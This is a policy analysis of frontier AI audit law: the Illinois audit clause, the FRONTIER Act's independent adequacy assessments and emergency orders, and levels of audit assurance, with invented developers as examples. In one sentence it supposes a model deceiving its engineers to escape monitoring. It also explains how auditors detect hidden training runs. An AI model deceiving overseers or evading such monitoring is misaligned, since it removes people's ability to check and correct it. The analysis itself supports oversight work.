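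The enacted text, Public Act 104-0538, matches none of these exactly. It requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section" (Section 10). The wording looks deliberate, because the same subsection refers elsewhere to materials published under "this Act". According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Senate adopted its last amendments on 21 May and approved the bill by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later without changing it.

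Section 10 covers more than the framework, so the auditor also has to check the transparency reports, compliance with the ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send to the state, normally every three months. Because those summaries are confidential, the auditor may be the only outsider who can compare them with the full assessments.

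The audit does not cover the duties to report critical safety incidents (Section 15), file a disclosure statement with the state (Section 18) or protect whistleblowers (Section 20). Suppose a developer discovers that a model has deceived its engineers to escape monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The company follows its internal response plan but takes two weeks to tell the state, although the law allows only 72 hours. It also demotes the engineer who urged it to report sooner. An auditor could learn all of this and still find that the company substantially complied with Section 10.

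The audit's boundary is less clear for incidents than for whistleblowers. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If Dogwood, an invented developer, promises in its framework to notify the state within 72 hours, a late report violates both the framework and Section 15, so the audit covers it. Dogwood could keep late reports out of the audit by omitting the promise.

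A provision on equivalent federal rules adds some confusion. It lets developers follow a federal regime instead of the Illinois act if, among other conditions, that regime requires independent audits of "critical safety incident reporting" at least as strict as the state's own. Its drafters may have believed that the Illinois audit covered incident reports. But the provision only sets a condition for accepting federal rules, so it is hard to read as widening the audit. The legislature could remove the doubt and close the gap by changing "this Section" to "this Act" in the audit clause.

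### The federal version

The FRONTIER Act's audit is still a proposal. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Section 4(c) of the U.S. House of Representatives bill copies most of the Illinois clause, including the report's required contents and signature, the 30-day publication deadline and the retention rule. The two differ mainly in what the auditor checks and what officials receive.

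| | Illinois, Section 10(d) | FRONTIER Act, Section 4(c), July text |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after qualifying, if later | One year after enactment, or 90 days after qualifying, if later |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with all of Section 10, including the framework | Compliance with the developer's framework |
| Minimum content of the framework | Ten topics set by statute | Topics set by statute, plus federal minimum requirements |
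| Access named in the text | Materials | Materials, records, personnel and systems |
| What officials receive | Redacted report | Redacted report; probably also an unredacted copy for the Commerce Department |

The federal auditor would have better access but a narrower scope. Transparency reports and false statements about risk would fall outside the audit unless the framework covered them. The bill also replaces "auditing standards" with auditing "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". The new wording more accurately describes a field with no agreed standards, but it gives an auditor even less to follow.

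The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill creates, would have 180 days after enactment to issue the minimum requirements and would review them every year. But Section 4(c) has the auditor measure the developer against its published framework, and does not mention these requirements. A framework that left out a compulsory topic could therefore get a clean audit, leaving the Under Secretary to notice the omission. In Illinois, the auditor would have to report it, because Section 10 requires the framework to cover the ten topics.

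The bill is also unclear about whether the Under Secretary would see the full audit report. The audit clause provides for a redacted report, both automatically and on request. A later clause requires a developer that redacts anything it publishes under Section 4 to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Together, the two clauses probably give the Under Secretary the full report and the federal and state attorneys general the redacted one. A developer could argue that the specific rule for audit reports overrides the general one. Congress should settle the point, because an official who can read the full report can tell whether the developer has redacted too much.

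### A faithful developer with a lax threshold

Suppose Dogwood earned $1 billion last year and $2 billion over the past 36 months. It has spent $4 billion on AI development in that time and has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It would need a compliance audit under both texts, but it would be too small for the federal adequacy assessment.

Under its framework, Dogwood treats a model as dangerous in biology, and promises extra safeguards, only if at least 90 per cent of novices who use it can complete a simulated biological attack. Before releasing a new model, Dogwood recruits 80 novices and gives half of them the model and the other half only the internet. With the model, 22 out of 40 (55 per cent) finish the simulation, compared with two out of 40 (5 per cent) with the internet alone. The model has made success 11 times as likely, but Dogwood releases it without extra safeguards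 because the success rate is below 90 per cent.

The Illinois auditor finds that Dogwood ran the test before release, recorded it properly and applied its threshold correctly. The framework covers all ten topics, and the transparency report accurately summarizes the results. On these facts, Dogwood has substantially complied, with no material deviations. The auditor's recommendations need only address how Dogwood can improve its compliance, and it already complies fully.

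A company with a stricter framework could do worse in its audit. Elm, another invented developer, treats a model as dangerous once 10 per cent of novices succeed. With its new model, five out of 40 succeed (12.5 per cent). Elm adds the safeguards it promised but releases the model with only one of the two signatures its framework requires. Its auditor therefore has a possible material deviation to report, even though Elm's model is much less dangerous than Dogwood's.

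An auditor would have two narrow grounds for objecting to Dogwood's threshold under the Illinois act. The act defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so an auditor might say that a threshold no model could ever reach doesn't mitigate anything. That argument would work against a threshold of 100 per cent on an impossible test, but Dogwood's 90 per cent threshold, though reckless, could be reached. The auditor could also object if Dogwood told the public that its model gave attackers no meaningful help, because Section 10 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but Dogwood can avoid this objection by being candid about the help its model gives.

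Akerman compares the Illinois approach to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose the facts and leaves the public to judge them. The comparison is apt, but it also shows the approach's weakness. An investor who dislikes what a company discloses can refuse to buy its shares. But the people who would die in a biological attack may not be Dogwood's customers, and they can't protect themselves by choosing another chatbot.

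Federal minimum requirements might change the result, depending on how the Under Secretary wrote them. The bill requires them to address each topic in the framework, including the risk thresholds "utilized by such developer". If a regulation required only that a framework state a biological threshold and explain it, Dogwood would add a paragraph of explanation and pass again. A stricter regulation could require extra safeguards for any model that at least doubles novices' rate of success. Dogwood would then have to lower its threshold, and its new model would far exceed the new one. The auditor would then check whether the company had added the safeguards before release.

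Dogwood might challenge the stricter regulation in court, arguing that the bill leaves the choice of thresholds to developers. Congress could prevent that by stating that the Under Secretary may set maximum levels of risk. It should also tell the auditor to check the framework against the regulations. Otherwise, if Dogwood ignored the new rule and kept its 90 per cent threshold, a Section 4(c) audit could still find that it had followed its framework.

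### The case for checking compliance

The audit is worth paying for even if Dogwood can pass it, because without an auditor the public would not know whether Dogwood ran the test at all, or whether 22 novices succeeded rather than 32. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. Critics who want a stricter threshold can make a much stronger case from figures an outsider has checked.

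Compliance is also something auditors can already assess. Two competent auditors should agree on whether a company finished a test before it released a model. They might disagree about whether a 10 per cent success rate in a simulation is tolerable, because nobody knows exactly how such a simulation relates to a real attack. It makes sense to start with compliance while researchers work on the harder question of which results are tolerable, provided that nobody presents a clean report as proof of safety.

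There is also a case for leaving thresholds to developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A regulator who set a required score on a particular test might find two years later that every model passed it, or that the test measured the wrong thing. This is a good reason to avoid detailed permanent rules, but a weaker one against minimum requirements that an official reviews every year, as the FRONTIER Act proposes.

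The most serious drawback of an audit is that it gives developers an incentive to remove ambitious commitments from their frameworks. Elm's lawyers, for example, would probably advise it to drop the second signature. Illinois partly addresses this by requiring a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company that weakened its threshold would have to defend the decision in public. However, that duty starts only in 2028, and an Illinois auditor will have no reason to object to anything a developer removed before then. Saving copies of the frameworks that companies publish in 2027 and comparing them with the ones in force when the audits begin would help show whether the mandate is weakening safety commitments.

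## The continuing assessment of whether safeguards are adequate

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act requires a very large frontier developer to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, regardless of what the developer promised in its framework. If Dogwood were large enough to be covered, an IVO could find its safeguards inadequate despite its 90 per cent threshold. The legal test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO could collect much of the evidence for that judgement, but the answer also depends on choices the bill does not make, such as whose benefits to count.

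### The IVO's work

Alder, the invented company with $8 billion in yearly revenue, would fall under Section 5. The U.S. House of Representatives bill gives it a year to retain an IVO, starting from the day the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security first licenses one that can take on a client. Since the Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules and must then review applications, Alder could probably wait 18 months or more after enactment before retaining one. If no qualified body applied for a licence, the duty to retain one would never begin.

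The IVO assesses Alder's framework, its governance, how it monitors risks and what it does about the risks it finds. The assessment includes models that Alder uses only internally. A developer may have an unreleased model work on its own code for months, with access to systems that no customer could reach, and an assessment limited to public products would miss this use.

Alder must give the IVO prompt access to unredacted documents, staff and systems. It may impose security and confidentiality rules, but only if they are reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The compliance auditor's access is more limited, because the bill expressly lets developers restrict that auditor's note-taking and copying. Oddly, the IVO clause does not mention public safety or national security, which are the best reasons for keeping the details of a biological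 test on the premises. If Alder materially limits access, the IVO must describe the limitation in its report.

The IVO decides how often to report based on how serious the risks are and how fast they change, but it must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and to Alder at the same time, which makes it harder for Alder to get a finding softened before officials read it. Each report lists any weaknesses and recommends corrections, and the IVO's lead assessor certifies that the report omits nothing material.

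Section 5 does not require Alder to wait for a favourable report before releasing a model. If Alder released one a week after a report, the next regular report might be almost six months away. The IVO would keep monitoring in the meantime, and the Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a critical safety incident. The IVO must also send a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

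### When the IVO finds a weakness

Suppose the IVO finds that a known trick gets past Alder's biological safeguards, and recommends a second filter. Alder has 14 days to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, Alder must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings together with the IVO's opinion, and publish its own high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report.

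Supplemental reports have a shorter timetable, with everything due to the Under Secretary within 21 days. But only the regular reports must be published, so the public might never read a supplemental report, even though it would contain the most urgent news.

Alder could also decline to add the filter. The bill penalises a developer that fails to retain an IVO, obstructs its access or misses a reporting deadline, but it does not plainly require the developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary's licensing regulations must deal with "circumstances mandating corrective action", and they could make some corrections compulsory. But the penalty clause in Section 5 lists the subsections it enforces, and those regulations are not among them. A company that met every deadline but ignored the recommendations could therefore reasonably argue that it had broken no rule.

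The developer would still face consequences, because customers, insurers and reporters could read that a federally licensed body thought its safeguards inadequate. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring a developer either to make each correction by a set date or persuade the Under Secretary that another measure works as well.

### Emergency orders

If the IVO determines that a model fails the benefit-over-risk test in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Section 8 of the bill then lets the Secretary suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The order can be narrow, for example disabling one feature or cutting off one group of users. Unless it provides otherwise, the order also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models that the company trains largely on its outputs.

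The Secretary has no deadline for acting on a referral and may act without a referral. The first step is normally a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order is issued, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the danger is too imminent to allow it.

A provisional order takes effect when the Secretary serves it and lasts at most 45 days. Alder would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold one and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must disclose the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define "adequate evidence", and it lets the Secretary choose the hearing officer.

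To keep the model offline for longer, the Secretary must issue a final order supported by a written finding and its factual basis. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal. The bill allows a final order only while the provisional order is in force, so if Alder asks for a hearing on day 10 and loses on day 40, the Secretary has five days to issue one. If the Secretary misses that deadline, he or she cannot issue a second provisional order unless the facts have materially changed, so a clerical delay could put a dangerous model back on sale.

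The company's protections against a mistaken or malicious order come late. Before a final order exists, courts can review a provisional one only on a constitutional claim. After that, only the federal district court in Washington can hear the challenge, and it can overturn the order only if the order is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Alder could lose more than a month of sales before any judge looked at the evidence.

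The bill also defines "imminent catastrophic risk" more broadly than the term suggests. It means a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster may be years away. Developers would argue for a narrower reading, in which the disaster itself must be close.

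Another difficulty is that the IVO and the Secretary apply different tests. The Secretary can suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever its benefits. The IVO has to refer such a model to the Secretary only if it also fails the benefit-over-risk test. If the IVO thought the model's benefits were larger than the risk, it would have no duty to tell the Secretary. Congress could fix this by requiring the IVO to refer every model it finds to present an imminent catastrophic risk.

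Section 8 applies to frontier developers of every size, but only very large ones have an IVO. Officials would have to learn of an emergency at Dogwood from an incident report, a tip, or the company itself.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The bill requires safeguards "adequate to ensure" that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. The obvious way to apply this is to compare expected values. The IVO would estimate the model's value to people over a year, add up the expected harm from each kind of catastrophe (its probability times the harm it would do), and compare the two.

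Suppose Alder's new model brings people $6 billion in benefits a year, and the IVO's main worry is a biological attack that would kill 100,000 people. If it values each life at $10 million, which is roughly what American agencies do when they weigh safety rules, the attack would cost about $1 trillion. The probability is harder. One way to estimate the number of successful attacks a year that the model would be responsible for is to multiply three figures:

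- the number of groups that try to carry out such an attack with the model's help;
- the share of them that get past the safeguards;
- the amount by which the model raises their chance of success.

The IVO can measure the second figure fairly well by paying skilled people to attack the safeguards. Trials with novices, like Dogwood's, give rough evidence about the third. Estimating the first requires intelligence about terrorist groups, much of which is secret, and the bill gives the IVO a right to the developer's information but not the government's.

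Suppose one group in five gets past the safeguards. With ten groups and an added chance of success of one in 1,000, the expected number of attacks is 0.002 a year, at an expected cost of $2 billion. With one group and an added chance of one in 10,000, the expected number is 0.00002 a year, at an expected cost of $20 million. The model's $6 billion in benefits exceeds both costs.

But it is not clear that the IVO should count the whole $6 billion. If existing models would give users 90 per cent of the same value, the new model adds only $600 million. The model would then pass under the low estimate of risk and fail under the high one. The bill does not specify whether to compare a model with the next best one or with having no AI. Nor does it specify whether the benefits include the developer's own profits, gains to foreign users, or medical discoveries that people hope the model will make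 in five years. The word "anticipated" leaves room for optimistic estimates, and the developer will have the most detailed forecasts.

Internal models make the problem worse because most of their immediate benefit goes to the company, in the form of faster research, while the public bears much of the risk. A drug regulator also weighs benefits against risks, but both usually fall on the same patients, and a clinical trial measures both. Many of the people who would die in an attack enabled by Alder's model would never have used it.

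The test can also be absurdly lenient or absurdly strict if it is applied mechanically. A model that was certain to contribute to one attack a year killing 60 people would cause $600 million of harm by the same valuation, and would pass easily if the IVO counted all $6 billion of its benefits. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth would fail, because its expected harm is about $80 billion. No evaluation available to an IVO could show that the chance of such an event was below one in a million.

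The IVO therefore needs a rule for unknown probabilities. The word "ensure" is a reason to use the cautious end of the plausible range, since safeguards hardly ensure a result that depends on an optimistic estimate being right. The licensing rules also favour caution, because an IVO can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to fail the test. But a sufficiently pessimistic IVO would fail every powerful model, and developers would look for a less cautious one.

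I think the test can work only as a structured judgement, and it would work best for comparing safeguards. In the example, a second filter that cut the share of groups getting through from one in five to one in 50 would lower the high estimate from $2 billion to $200 million, so the model would pass even with only its $600 million of added benefits. An IVO can defend recommending that filter without knowing exactly how many terrorist groups exist.

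But the bill does not require this comparison. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate once a model's benefits exceed its risk, even if another cheap filter would remove most of the remaining danger. American courts deciding negligence cases commonly consider whether a reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm, and an IVO should do the same. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments, and could use them to define the baseline for benefits, specify how to treat uncertain probabilities, and require IVOs to consider cheap precautions. Without such rules, two competent IVOs could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

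### The June draft and the European code

The benefit-over-risk test comes from the Great American AI Act, the June U.S. House draft behind the FRONTIER Act. Section 112 of the draft would have had a single licensed IVO both check compliance and judge whether safeguards were adequate at every large frontier developer. The size threshold was more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, so Dogwood, with $1 billion, would have faced an adequacy assessment under the draft but would not face one under the July bill.

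In a combined audit, one team sees both what the company promised in its safety plan and whether that plan is adequate. Such an audit also costs more, and few organisations could do it. The June draft would have required developers to retain a licensed IVO within a year of enactment, even if none existed. The July version sensibly sets a later start date, but its higher size threshold lets a company like Dogwood keep a reckless safety plan.

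The June draft's emergency provisions were weaker. The IVO had seven days to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Attorney General and participating state attorneys general, who could sue for penalties or an injunction. The referral was required only if the risk came from a failure to comply with the section. The audit scheme would also have expired three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, leaving time for perhaps four half-yearly reports.

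The European Union relies more on outside testing of models than on outside judgments of whether safeguards are adequate. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. The two main exceptions are when a model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, and when a developer has searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

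The first exception saves repeated work on minor updates, but the developer is the first to judge the similarity. The second accounts for a shortage of evaluators, although it removes the outside check where expertise is scarcest. The FRONTIER Act also delays its assessment until an IVO has capacity, but the delay applies to the whole scheme rather than to a single company that has failed to find an evaluator.

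Under the code, the developer also sets the levels of risk it will accept and explains why they are appropriate. European officials can challenge its reasoning, and the AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The outside evaluator supplies evidence for that decision and does not have to put a value on the model's benefits. Existing testing organisations already know how to do this more modest job.

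### Anthropic's bill and its critics

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill in October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

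The draft's resemblance to the FRONTIER Act does not extend to how a model can be blocked. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove a foreseeable and imminent risk that met the usual thresholds for casualties or damage. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). It would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

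Critics also objected to the evaluators, who would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Hashim added that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so only Congress could tighten the rules. But he said the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research.

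*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino described the draft as a translation of the company's published proposals that did not include everything the company wanted. He promised to revise the wording on state laws. He defended a meaningful standard of proof for blocking models as protection against abuse, and compared the procedure to the one for urgent workplace dangers. He agreed that the standard must not be so high that officials never use the power. He also wrote that the casualty threshold came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it.

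Mowshowitz rejected the comparison with workplace safety because a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wants officials to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He thinks they need this power all the more because an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

A court new to a technical dispute could take weeks to understand it while the model stayed in use. But the FRONTIER Act lets one political appointee shut down a company's main product for up to 45 days without ordinary court review, and a vindictive official could do great damage in that time. Congress could keep the immediate suspension but require a judge to approve it within, say, ten days for it to continue.

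Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a tougher position on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejected a pause in AI development and outlined legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving their successors, and the pace of the whole industry. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would carry out compulsory tests. Evaluators would also work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee.

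Under these principles, the government could use a defined administrative process to block a release, training run or internal use that presented an unacceptable risk. The leaked bill had self-certified evaluators and a court petition, so Amodei's outline is much closer to the FRONTIER Act on both points. The outline goes further than either bill in one respect, because both bills require an imminent risk and a risk can be unacceptable without being imminent. However, "unacceptable" is no easier to measure than "outweigh", and Amodei called the outline an early one. Legislative text would show how much of the October draft Anthropic has abandoned.

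Anthropic has taken some of the steps voluntarily. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and, according to Stanton, waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research to improve later ones. Amodei does not think voluntary steps are enough, because one company that refused to take them could put the public at risk.

| Design | Outside examiner | What the examiner assesses | How officials can stop a model |
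|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed IVO, for very large developers | Whether safeguards make benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary's emergency order |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Licensed IVO, for developers with over $500 million in revenue | The same, plus compliance | Lawsuit by an attorney general |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | The model's performance in tests of systemic risk | European Commission order under the AI Act |
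| Anthropic's leaked bill | Registered evaluators who certify themselves | Catastrophic risk from models and company practices | Federal court order, on a petition from the Commerce Department |
| Amodei's November outline | Government agencies or licensed organisations, plus embedded evaluators | Biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks | Government decision through an administrative process |

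### The bill's status in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act was still a proposal in early December 2026. As of 9 September, the U.S. House record for H.R. 9925 showed no action after the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on 23 July. Trahan's November update may change some details of Sections 5 and 8.

If the bill does not pass before a new Congress meets in early January 2027, it will die, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again in a House and Senate that Democrats will control. Senate Democrats have promised to make AI legislation a priority, but it is less certain that a bill could become law. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan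 thought that Republicans, having seen the consequences of inaction, might be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety.

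## Levels of assurance and how to tie them to thresholds

Neither the Illinois act nor the FRONTIER Act specifies how sure an auditor must be before signing a report. One auditor might spend three weeks reading documents that the developer chose, while another spends a year inside the company checking its logs. Both could write that the developer "substantially complied", and readers would have to judge from the description of methods how far to trust that conclusion.

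Accountants distinguish two levels of confidence, and Brundage and colleagues propose four for frontier AI. An audit at the lowest of these four levels cannot establish whether a developer followed its own framework, which is most of what the Illinois auditor has to decide.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISAE 3000, the international attestation standard, allows an accountant to offer two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the accountant gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. For *limited assurance*, the accountant gathers less evidence and draws a weaker conclusion. *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, notes that the risk of a wrong conclusion never falls to zero, so nobody can offer absolute assurance.

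The wording of the report shows whether it gives reasonable or limited assurance. FRAS Canada's *What is the difference between reasonable and limited assurance?* explains that reasonable assurance leads to a positive conclusion, for example that a company complied with the rules in all material respects. With limited assurance, the accountant reports only that nothing came to light to suggest otherwise, which is easier to write honestly the less the accountant has examined.

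Accountants use the word "audit" only for the more thorough of two levels of assurance. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the board that writes the international standards, equates an audit of financial statements with reasonable assurance and a "review" with limited assurance. An Illinois auditor who borrowed ISAE 3000 would have good reason to aim for reasonable assurance, because the act calls the work an audit and has the lead auditor certify the results. But the act does not name a level, so a developer that wanted a cheaper engagement could argue that limited assurance is enough.

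### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues number their AI Assurance Levels from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and has to take less on the company's word. Dogwood, the invented developer with the 90 per cent threshold for biological danger, can illustrate the differences.

At AAL-1, the auditor studies one system, mostly through an API (a connection that lets outside software send questions to a model). Dogwood supplies several versions of the model and lets the auditor switch off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. The auditor can find abilities that show up in standard tests and glaring gaps in the company's documents. But the auditor largely accepts the company's records, such as a file showing that Dogwood ran a safety test in March. A review of one model also misses other dangers, such as theft. *How frontier AI companies could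 implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that controls on a model do not stop a thief from copying its weights.

An AAL-2 auditor spends months on an audit and relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor interviews staff in several departments, reads records of decisions, and reruns a sample of Dogwood's tests to see whether the results match. The auditor also compares statistical patterns in the models' outputs to confirm that the audited model is the one customers use. These checks should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results in the areas the auditor samples, but probably not a second model that Dogwood had trained in secret.

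AAL-3 is designed to catch most concealment of that kind. The auditor stays for years, has full access to every model's internals, and can examine any system or decision. One important tool is compute accounting, which compares the work a company's chips could have done with the projects it has disclosed. If Dogwood's chips performed 10^26 operations in a year and its disclosed projects account for 7 × 10^25, the auditor has 3 × 10^25 operations to explain, enough for a substantial hidden training run.

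At AAL-4, auditors assume the company may be cheating with great skill and large resources. They use hardware that can prove which computations it performed, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and inspect buildings without warning. Several teams work independently, so that fooling one does not fool the rest. Brundage and colleagues took the idea partly from arms control, and suggest the United States and China might need such audits to verify an agreement on AI safety.

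| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | Taken on trust | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | API access to one system; selected documents | Most company statements | Standard tests found no sign of a given dangerous ability | Yes |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals; logs, decision records and staff | That samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its release rules for this model | Probably, with a cooperative company |
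| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything, with continuous monitoring | That monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | No undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Not yet |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, plus physical inspection and tamper-evident records | Well-studied cryptography, and that no unknown method of evasion exists | The company complied even if it was trying to cheat | No |

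The costs are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment.

Recent work at Anthropic suggests that they were about right on AAL-2. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR then assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This assessment covered a single topic at a willing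 company, so it does not show that an auditor could get the same access across the whole of a company that resented the audit.

The assessment also exposed two problems that better access does not solve. First, an auditor may have good grounds for confidence that nobody else can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted material. Second, an auditor with full access may still not know what the evidence means. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which left both METR's and Anthropic's researchers very uncertain.

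### Thorough checks of weak standards

A higher level of assurance makes an auditor's conclusion more reliable, but it does not make the company safer. An AAL-3 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that Dogwood follows its framework, even though that framework sets a lax threshold. An AAL-1 review would give only weak evidence about Elm, a much more cautious company with a stricter threshold. An auditor can also conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

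Legislators therefore have to set the standard and the level of assurance separately. Raising only the level makes the public more certain that a company met its standard, even if that standard is weak. If legislators raise the standard but not the level, few people will be able to tell whether the companies that claim to meet it actually do. Advertising an "AAL-3 audit" without naming the standard could lead customers to confuse the two, so audit reports should state both on the first page.

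### Placing the American audits on the scale

None of the American texts mentions these levels, so any placement is an interpretation.

The Illinois audit falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The auditor assesses whether a company's practice matches its framework and the rest of Section 10. Doing this properly requires AAL-2, because Brundage and colleagues list gaps between documents and practice among the things AAL-1 cannot detect. But the Illinois General Assembly guaranteed access only to "materials", set no minimum length for the work, and let developers restrict note-taking. An auditor with a cooperative client could reach AAL-2, but one who only read files for three weeks would barely reach AAL-1 and might never interact with the model. Adding "personnel and systems" to the access clause would raise the level more than any other short amendment.

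The compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, already includes those words, which puts it at AAL-2 for access. But the bill does not require the auditor to rerun any tests or to confirm that the model in the file is the one on sale. An auditor who does only what the bill requires could therefore have AAL-2 access and still produce an AAL-1 report.

The adequacy assessment for very large developers clearly meets AAL-2 and has some features of AAL-3. It continues all year and covers internal use and the company's governance as well as its models. The Under Secretary can read the supporting evidence and order another assessment to reproduce a finding, a role similar to that of the body that inspects auditors' work at AAL-3. But the bill does not require compute accounting or more than one auditor, and AAL-3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

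The Under Secretary could close part of that gap without new legislation, because the bill requires regulations on the minimum content of these assessments. The bill contains no equivalent power over how auditors carry out compliance audits. The closest is a power to prescribe "approaches, formats, and procedures" for reports. That might be enough to make auditors state their level of assurance.

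### Four ways to choose the level

The simplest design sets one level for every developer the law covers. Everyone knows the rule in advance, and readers can compare companies. At AAL-2, the fee would not be a serious obstacle. A $1 million fee is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the smallest that Illinois covers, and about 0.01 per cent for Alder, which has $8 billion. The shortage of qualified people is a bigger constraint, and each outsider given access to model weights adds to the risk of a leak. A single high level would use up the experts on companies that may not need them, while a single low level would give an auditor only three weeks and API access to examine a company with dozens of models.

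A second design raises the level with the size of the company, as the FRONTIER Act does. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, argued in a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that linking coverage to development spending avoids "one-size-fits-all mandates". A technical argument for this design is that auditors have to do more work at larger companies to reach equally firm conclusions. An auditor who studies a company's only model for three weeks can learn most of what there is to know about that company, but the same study at Alder would miss internal models, special versions for large customers and everything still in training. The disadvantage is that a small company with a very dangerous model would get the shallower audit.

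Lawmakers could instead raise the assurance level when a model crosses a capability threshold, for instance when it at least doubles novices' success in a simulated attack. This ties assurance much more closely to the danger, but somebody has to decide when a model has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how hard that can be even with private data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

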